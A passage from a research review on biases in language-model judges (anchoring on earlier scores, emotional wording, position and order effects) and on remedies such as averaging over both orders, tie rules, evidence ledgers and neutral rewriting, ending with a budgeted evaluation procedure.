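Huang and colleagues also used activation patching to find which internal states of Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model, affected its answers to ten questions on which it had shown anchoring. States at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" affected the final answer only before the middle layers. The model's own first answer, "higher" or "lower", had little effect on it, which is evidence against the idea that the model anchors on its own reply.

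The researchers conclude that anchoring is shallow, but their experiment may show when the anchor's value leaves its original position rather than when it changes the estimate. Attention moves information between tokens from layer to layer. Once the last token's state contains the anchor's value, changing the state at the anchor's own position no longer has much effect.

### A random score shown to a judge

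Judge models often see earlier scores. For example, a program may reject an answer, ask for a revision and send the new version back with the old score attached. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether seeing the old score changes the new one. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of moderate to good quality, five each of summaries, code reviews, pieces of creative writing and factual answers. Eight models then scored the texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

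Each judge rated every text with no note, with a note saying it was a revision, and with a note that also gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew the previous score at random from 0 to 3.99, so it was always a fail and had no connection with the text's quality. They requested 100 ratings for each combination of judge, text, note and temperature. With four temperatures, that made 192,000 ratings in total.

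The table compares the full note with no note.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
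| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the full note, although the drop was tiny for Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B. The two increases in the pass rate could be due to chance. More capable models were not clearly less affected, since Claude and GPT-4.1 had the largest drops. The drop varied more with the type of text than with the temperature. Scores fell by about 0.3 points for creative writing, summaries and factual answers, but by only 0.05 for code reviews.

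Lack of room at the top of the scale can't explain the whole drop, because scores also fell by 0.23 points where the average without a note was between 3.0 and 4.5.

The researchers then used real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. Human reviewers had sorted 441 messages into three classes, and an older classifier had mislabelled about half of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it saw no earlier label, but only 11.3% when a note included the wrong label. For messages the older classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers added a wrong label chosen at random, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without a note, it switched 17 to the wrong label in the note.

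#### Does the value of the score matter?

If the previous score acts as an anchor in the usual sense, a lower value should pull harder. A proportional pull follows the formula

new score = old score + k × (anchor − old score)

where k corresponds to the anchoring index. Suppose a judge would normally give a text 4.5, and k is 0.3. A previous score of 1.0 would lower the rating by 1.05 points, while a previous score of 3.9 would lower it by only 0.18. In a threshold response, by contrast, any failing score lowers the rating by the same amount.

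Kapetanovic and colleagues found a threshold-like response when GPT-4.1 scored one piece of creative writing. Its average score was 5.00 without a note, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full note. The probability that the score began with a 4 rose from 7% to almost 100%, and was nearly the same for previous scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of this pattern in a similar test, while the two larger Llama models hardly responded to the note.

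The result is less conclusive than it looks, because the first digit doesn't show smaller changes in the score. If a judge gave 4.2 after a previous score of 1.0 and 4.6 after a previous score of 3.9, both of its scores would start with 4.

On a summary about relativity, the value clearly did matter. GPT-4.1's rating rose by 0.267 points for each extra point in the previous score. The previous scores averaged 2.475, and the rating without a note was 4.245, so a proportional pull predicts a change of

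0.267 × (2.475 − 4.245) = −0.47

The actual change was −0.43, so a proportional pull is enough to explain the whole drop on this task. The same model seems to have responded to the presence of the note in one case and to the value of the score in the other, and two texts are too few to tell which response is more typical.

#### Bias or reasonable deference?

A previous score differs from a number on a wheel because it looks like testimony. The judges did not know that the scores were random, and a careful human assessor might also give some weight to a colleague's opinion. Suppose the judge gives the earlier score r times as much weight as its own reading of the text:

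combined score = (own score + r × earlier score) / (1 + r)

A slope of 0.267 corresponds to r = 0.36, so GPT-4.1 gave the earlier score a little over a third as much weight as its own judgement. That isn't obviously too much weight for a second opinion. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in which earlier scores helped people whose individual ratings were noisy.

The judge also has reason to give the earlier score less weight, because the note described the text as a revision and the score might belong to a worse draft. A threshold response is harder to defend, since a 1.0 should count against the text more than a 3.9, unless the judge takes from the note only that an earlier attempt failed. Even sensible deference is a problem if the second score is meant to be an independent check. A judge that defers to a wrong first label will miss errors it could otherwise have corrected, as GPT-4.1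 did with the compliance messages.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) can separate deference from anchoring because it presents the same number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. A model that follows the number only when it is attributed to the reliable source is deferring. If the model follows the random number just as closely, deference is a poor explanation. The numbers are too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, so a model that knows the answer can reasonably ignore them in both conditions.

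### An emotional passage before a neutral case

The clearest test of emotional anchoring in the strict sense would use an emotional passage unrelated to the case. A user might describe a friend's funeral and then ask how likely it is that the cashier took the £200. The funeral should affect the model's estimate no more than a description of a train timetable would.

Tak and colleagues came close to inducing a mood in this way. Besides steering models internally, they prompted them with emotional scenes and characters and told them to simulate a feeling. They then gave the models decisions that psychologists have studied in people. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model.

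Some effects of the emotional prompts on Qwen3-4B matched findings in people. Fear makes people avoid risks, and anger makes them accept more. After a fear prompt, the model almost never gambled, and after an anger prompt it accepted some gambles that were worth less on average than the safe option. But sadness, which makes people less reluctant to bet on unknown odds, made the model slightly more reluctant. People also give more when they are sad, but the emotional prompts had no consistent effect on the model's welfare allocations.

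These results don't establish that emotion carries over into the model's judgements, because the prompts asked for the emotion and the model may simply have acted it out. Tak and colleagues also note that emotions influence people more when their source is not obvious, and an explicit instruction makes the source obvious.

#### Tests that vary position

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* found no extra effect from putting emotional sentences first in its maths experiment, but that result is weak evidence about moral or legal judgements.

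Temkit tested whether the position of negative verdicts in a code-review conversation affects a model's next verdict. It gave two small models a history of fifty verdicts, 45 of them evenly balanced between positive and negative, and placed five extra negative verdicts at the start, at the end or throughout. The probability of a "no" on the next item changed by 36 points when the five came first, 39 when they came last and 38 when they were spread out. Early verdicts therefore had no special influence, but the experiment varied approval and rejection, not emotion.

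Temkit describes its effect as a pull towards the earlier verdicts, but that direction is also in doubt. The average score after mostly negative histories was −0.113, which by the paper's definition means "no" became about 11 points less likely. In a separate test of two models' token probabilities, "yes" became more likely after both positive and negative histories. Earlier verdicts clearly affect later ones, but these figures don't show that the effect is anchoring.

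Earlier material can move a judgement away from it as well as towards it. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models gave documents lower relevance scores after reading highly relevant ones, which psychologists call a contrast effect. A harrowing story might similarly make the next case seem mild, so a test of emotional carry-over should allow for effects in both directions.

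#### What is still missing

None of these experiments places an unrelated emotional passage both before and after the same neutral case, compares it with a neutral passage of equal length, and also gives the same material to people. The neutral passage is needed because almost any earlier text may change a model's judgement. When Temkit replaced the earlier verdicts with fifty factual questions and answers, including one about the capital of France, Llama 3.2 3B's probability of a "no" on code reviews still changed by 18 points. GPT-4.1 Nano's changed by 5 points, which could be chance.

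The model's own reply is another complication. If a user describes the funeral in one message and asks about the cashier in the next, a chat model will usually reply sympathetically in between, and that reply becomes part of its input. To isolate the story's effect, researchers would need to put the story and the case in a single message. Comparing this with the two-message version would show how much the sympathetic reply adds.

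### What makes an effect human-like?

Saying that a model has a human bias can mean several things, which need different evidence:

- Direction: the judgement moves the same way as people's.
- Size: it moves by a similar amount on the same materials and scale.
- Dose response: a stronger cue has a larger effect, and the increase follows a similar curve.
- Moderators: the same conditions, such as knowledge or an early answer, strengthen or weaken the effect.
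- Response to warnings: telling the judge to ignore the cue has a similar result.
- Mechanism: the same kind of process produces the effect.

A match in direction is the weakest evidence that models are affected as people are, because there are only two directions and many unrelated processes could produce the same one. The size of an effect is hard to interpret on its own, as the range of Vaccaro's results shows. Dose response (how the effect changes with the strength of the prompt) and moderators (what makes the effect stronger or weaker) are more informative. Tak and colleagues found that even a mild fear prompt stopped a model from gambling altogether, which matches the direction of the human effect but not its dose response.

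A similar response to warnings isn't strong evidence either. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that human anchoring persists even when people know about it and have reasons to be accurate. GPT-4.1's drop on the relativity summary was also about as large when the prompt told it to disregard the previous score. But with that warning, the value of the previous score no longer mattered, and research on people gives no obvious reason to expect the drop to persist when the value stops mattering.

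Models may also reproduce human results because their training data describes the experiments. Bose tested this with a famous study of conformity, in which actors unanimously give a wrong answer about the length of a line. GPT-OSS-120B never followed the group when the prompt described a routine task. When the prompt named the experiment, it followed the group 83% of the time, sometimes stating the right answer before giving the group's wrong one. Naming the experiment had little effect on anchoring, so familiarity doesn't explain every match with human results.

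#### Why repeated runs are not a sample of people

A thousand runs of one model on the same prompt differ only in the random draws that select each token, whereas a thousand people differ in what they know, what they have experienced and how they use a rating scale. The runs show very precisely how that model responds to the prompt, but they count as repeated measurements of one participant, with no memory carried over from one run to the next.

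Treating runs of a model as if they were people can reverse a finding. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences. When Bose had a model state a preference and guess how common it was, the guesses were 4 to 19 points too low compared with further runs of the same model, nearly all of which had the same preference. The same guesses might have been reasonable for a human population.

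The narrow spread of repeated runs can also distort effect sizes, because researchers often divide a shift by the standard deviation of the ratings. A shift of 0.3 points is 0.6 standard deviations if a model's runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but only 0.2 if people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. The same problem arises when comparing models. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that Claude's scores fell by far more points than Llama-3.2-3B's, but Claude's drop was smaller in standard deviations (0.44 compared with 0.71).

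Giving each run a different personality doesn't create a realistic population. In another of Bose's tests, a model given an agreeable character agreed to a burdensome request every time, and one given a disagreeable character almost never did, whether or not the other party had first done it a favour. The answers depended on the character description rather than on the favour, whose effect the test was meant to measure. Using many different models is better, but they share much of their training data and are not a random sample of any population.

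#### Guilt, emotion and triage

The table applies the criteria to the reversed criminal cases, the emotions that Saim and Jiang inserted into moral cases, and the triage conversations.

| Criterion | Order of evidence and guilt | Inserted emotions | Position of the chief complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Same as people: higher guilt with incriminating evidence last | Mostly follows valence; only one of four annotators did the same | No reliable effect in models |
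| Size | 1.5 points for GPT-4o, 0.4 for GPT-5.2, 1.3 for people | Up to 1.2 points; people about 0.2, but very uncertain | No effect to compare |
| Dose response | No comparison with people | No comparison with people | No effect to compare |
| Moderators | An early rating widens the gap in both, but shifts the ratings differently | Remorse raises ratings in both | No effect to compare |
| Warnings | Three instructions failed to remove the effect; no matching human test | No comparison with people | No effect to compare |
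| Mechanism | Unknown | Unproven | Content of the complaint seems to matter more than its place |

The guilt ratings are the strongest evidence of a human-like effect, at least for GPT-4o. In triage, models and clinicians differed clearly in accuracy and in how long they waited before deciding, but there was no clear difference in how strongly they anchored. The effect of the inserted emotions is the hardest to assess, because the human comparison used only four annotators.

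The most useful missing experiment would be one that varies the strength of the exonerating part. The belief-adjustment model of human judgement predicts that halving this strength should halve the difference between the two orders. If GPT-4o's difference of 1.2 points, with a single rating, fell to about 0.6 and people's fell in the same proportion, that would be much better evidence of similarity than another match in direction.

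## What reduces these effects, and what is lost?

Averaging a judgement over both orders removes a constant position bias but takes twice as many model calls. Recording a tie when the orders disagree avoids false winners but makes similar answers harder to separate. Listing the facts in a structured record can also reduce order effects, although in one experiment irrelevant text of the same length, used in place of the record, produced most of the improvement. Rewriting a case in neutral language can remove facts that matter, and few tests have measured how well it works.

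### Averaging over two orders

Let q be the score that a judge would give an answer without any position effect. If the answer gains b points when it comes first and loses b points when it comes second, the average of the two scores is

[(q + b) + (q − b)] / 2 = q

The position effect cancels whatever its size or direction.

For choices between two answers, *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) models the log-odds that a judge prefers answer i to answer j as sᵢ − sⱼ + b when i comes first and sᵢ − sⱼ − b when it comes second, where s is an answer's strength and b is the position effect. Averaging the log-odds over both orders removes b, but averaging the probabilities does not remove it completely. If the difference in strength is 2 and b is also 2, the judge prefers the better answer 98% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 74%, compared with 88%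 for a judge with no position effect, so the better answer still wins but its lead is understated.

Cai and colleagues therefore estimate b separately for each judge. This doesn't require showing every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, many times each and always with the first-named answer shown first. The three log-odds add up to

(s_A − s_B + b) + (s_B − s_C + b) + (s_C − s_A + b) = 3b

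so b is a third of the total. The method fails if one reference answer always comes first, because its strength and the bonus for coming first then always appear together.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Averaging the probabilities from both orders doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

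#### When the average is still wrong

The position effect cancels only if an answer gains as much from coming first as it loses from coming second. An emotional answer might gain more from coming first than a plain one does, as in this invented example.

| Answer | Fair score | Score when first | Score when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.0 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Emotional | 6.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 7.2 |

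The emotional answer gains 1.4 points when shown first and loses only 0.2 when shown second, so its average is 0.6 too high. It wins by 0.2 points when it should lose by 0.4. More runs would make the average more precise but would not remove this error.

An average can also hide how unstable a judge is. A judge that scores an answer 4 in one order and 8 in the other has the same average as one that scores it 6 both times, but if the pass mark is 5, only the first judge's decision depends on the order. Evaluators should therefore report the gap between orders beside the average, or the spread if they use several orders. For rubrics, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that three to five orders bring most of the benefit.

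### Recording disagreements as ties

Many evaluators count a win only when the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends this rule, and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) applies it to all pairwise comparisons.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the rule with five judges on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar. LLMBar pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the reference verdict.

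| Judge | MT-Bench: one order | MT-Bench: tie rule | LLMBar: one order | LLMBar: tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Declaring a tie when the two orders disagree helped slightly on MT-Bench, where a tie can be the right verdict, and hurt on LLMBar, where a tie always counts as wrong. When a judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, using one order at random scores half a point on average, but the tie rule scores zero. The expected loss is therefore about half the share of pairs on which the orders disagree. GPT-4o's drop of 11 points would correspond to disagreement on roughly 22% of pairs. Giving each tie half a point would remove this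 loss on average, so the drop doesn't mean that the judge became worse at recognising good answers.

The number of ties also depends on the prompt. With a minimal prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 ended with ties on 32.8% of MT-Bench pairs. When Soumik also asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, ties fell to 12.5% and agreement with people rose to 69.5%.

Ties occur mostly in close pairs, where an evaluator most needs help. Gemma-3-4B, for example, can separate the best school texts from the worst, but Brocai and Becker point out that it can't put the middle of the ranking in order.

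#### Calibrated ties and lost resolution

A tie is informative when the two answers are equally good, or when careful people can't tell which is better either. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, call the second kind a calibrated tie. They contrast it with a loss of resolution, in which the judge returns a tie although people see a clear difference. Their ties came from instructing the judge to ignore citations, but recording a tie when the two orders disagree can also discard useful verdicts.

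The models were biased towards answers with citations. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the version with added citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. A strict instruction to disregard citations correctly changed all of these verdicts to ties.

The researchers then used 100 pairs in which both final answers were right, but the answer with citations left out a step in the supporting evidence. Both human annotators preferred the complete, plain answer in 91 pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose the plain answer under increasingly strict instructions.

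| Judge | Choose the better answer | Ignore citations | Correctness first | Tie if equally correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% |

The collapse in the last column is unsurprising, because that instruction required a tie whenever both final answers were right. The "correctness first" results are more worrying, because that instruction let the judge use the completeness of the evidence as a tiebreaker, yet Claude returned ties on 42 of the 100 pairs and DeepSeek on 33. A human annotator had also chosen a tie on only 5 of the pairs in each group. In another 100 pairs, where people mostly chose ties, the judges' ties were much easier to defend.

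A two-step method largely avoided the loss. The first call converted both answers into records of the final answer, the supporting facts and any missing support, leaving out the citation formatting. The second call compared the records. With this method, the three judges chose the complete answer 97% to 100% of the time, but it cost five to six times as much as a single call. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the first call may do part of the judging, since it has to identify missing support.

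### A ledger of the evidence

Restructuring can also be applied to conflicting evidence. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave three Qwen models 500 invented cases with conflicting reports, for example about whether a binder was in the upper or lower cabinet. Each report gave the time of the event, so moving the text did not change the timeline. Just before the question, the researchers inserted one of four additions:

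- Sham: source labels and organisational text about as long as the ledger, with no useful information.
- Prose: a restatement of the relevant facts, such as how often each source had been right before.
- Ledger: the same facts, arranged by source and by how the pieces of evidence were related.
- Ledger and rule: the ledger plus advice on weighing evidence, including that text order alone should not decide the answer.

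The table shows the order effect in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured the answer whose supporting text came first, and a negative number means it favoured the one whose text came last.

| Model | No addition | Sham | Prose | Ledger | Ledger and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +16.7 | +34.9 | +26.4 | +26.5 | +26.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −41.8 | −16.0 | −6.6 | −2.1 | −1.7 |
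| Qwen3.6-27B | −26.7 | −11.7 | −3.3 | −2.2 | −1.4 |

The sham contained nothing that could have helped a model weigh the evidence, but it alone reduced the order effect from 41.8 to 16.0 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 26.7 to 11.7 points in Qwen3.6-27B. In Qwen3.5-27B, this was about two-thirds of the almost 40-point reduction that would have been credited to the ledger without the sham as a comparison.

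In all three models in the table, the sham shifted the balance towards early text by 15 to 26 points, possibly because it put more distance between the last report and the question, weakening the advantage of coming last. The shift helped the two larger models, which favoured late text, but doubled the smaller model's preference for early text. Adding text to reduce a bias towards late text can therefore worsen a bias towards early text.

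Compared with the sham, restating the facts in prose brought the order effect 8 to 9 points closer to zero in every model. Arranging them as a ledger clearly helped further only in Qwen3.5-27B, where it brought the effect another 4.5 points closer to zero. The added rule made no detectable difference to order effects, but it made the two larger models rely much more on a source's past accuracy.

The prose restatement also made the larger models less sensitive to whether two reports came from independent evidence. The ledger restored most of that sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues built their ledgers from facts they had written into the cases, but in a real case, a person or a model would have to extract the facts and might miss some.

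Tests of other remedies also need a sham prompt, which adds text but no advice. Warnings, rubrics and requests for careful thought all lengthen the prompt, so an experimenter who compares the longer prompt only with the original can't tell whether the advice worked or whether any extra text would have had the same effect.

### Rewriting a case in neutral language

Tone had little effect when judges scored one answer at a time, but it can change the result of a side-by-side comparison. Lukassen and colleagues paired correct answers to maths and science questions, with one explained more clearly than the other. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the clearer answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical typed decision model picked it 42% of the time, down from 99%. Recent language models used as judges were similarly susceptible.

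Part of this drop may be justified, because an emotional rewrite can also make an explanation less clear. Some rewrites changed nearly every model's verdict and others changed almost none, possibly because some damaged the explanation more than others.

Rewriting everything in neutral language before judging it seems an obvious remedy, but the rewrite can remove facts along with the tone. Suppose the cashier handed the £200 to a stranger, "shaking with fear because the man had threatened his daughter". Invented ratings of how much the cashier is to blame, from 1 to 10, might be:

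| Version | Blame |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 |
| Neutral: he feared for his daughter after the man threatened her | 3.3 |
| Neutral, with the threat and the fear deleted | 6.0 |

Removing the emotional wording raises the rating by 0.3 points, and deleting the facts raises it by another 2.7. Someone who compared only the first and last versions would see a 3-point difference and might conclude that the original wording had badly biased the model. Deleting a mention of remorse could similarly distort a judgement about sentencing.

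Existing checks can miss such deletions. In *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini is told to rewrite emotional texts while keeping all facts, names and numbers. A second model then measures how often the rewrite contradicts the original. But "he gave the money to a stranger" doesn't contradict the fuller account. To find deletions, an evaluator also has to check whether the rewrite still supports each claim in the original.

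Another problem is that language models add emotional wording when they revise text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, ordinary revisions increased positive wording by 37% to 54%, and one revision removed the drawbacks of self-driving cars from an essay. Those models had no instruction to write neutrally, so the results show a risk for neutral rewriting but not how often it fails.

The best evidence for neutral rewriting comes from the maths experiment by Dokme and colleagues, where it restored most of the accuracy lost to emotional wording. Maths problems suit this method because emotion has no bearing on the answer. No comparable test seems to exist for moral or legal cases.

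### Warnings, expert personas and requested reasoning

Warnings are unreliable. Every typed decision model remained sensitive to order despite an instruction to ignore it, and warning GPT-4.1 to disregard an earlier score did not shrink the drop in its rating of a summary. Telling GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to act as legal experts did not reliably change the order effect in their guilt ratings. Asking for reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%, but the other four judges Soumik tested gained at most 4 points. Higher accuracy also doesn't by itself show that order matters less.

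### A procedure for a limited budget

An evaluator with 1,000 cases to judge could proceed as follows:

1. Decide which facts, including emotions, should count for the question.
2. Choose 50 varied cases, some of them close, and run each one twice in each order. These 200 calls show how often verdicts differ between orders and between identical runs. For ratings that vary as much as in the earlier example of 20 cases, the average order effect will have a standard error of about 0.13 points.
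3. Avoid using identical answers for this test. In a check by Zhao and colleagues, two judges called every identical pair a tie, although order had affected their verdicts when one answer contained citations.
4. If tone is a concern, write neutral and emotional versions of ten cases by hand, check that each version supports every claim in the other, and run both versions twice. These 40 calls will reveal only large effects.
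5. In the main run, randomise the order for every case, which costs nothing. Spend a second call, with the order reversed, on the close cases. Lukassen and colleagues found that, in most of their bias tests, an irrelevant change reversed 30% of verdicts given with less than 60% confidence and 3% of those given with more than 90%. Confidence was a poor guide to the effects of tone, however, so this step doesn't replace the tone test.
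6. Record both the average and the gap between orders. Count a disagreement as half a win for each answer in a ranking, and send it to a person if the individual decision matters.
7. Before adopting a longer prompt as a remedy, test it on the 50 cases against irrelevant text of the same length in the same place.

If a fifth of the cases are close, the first six steps take 1,440 calls, compared with 2,000 for running every case in both orders.
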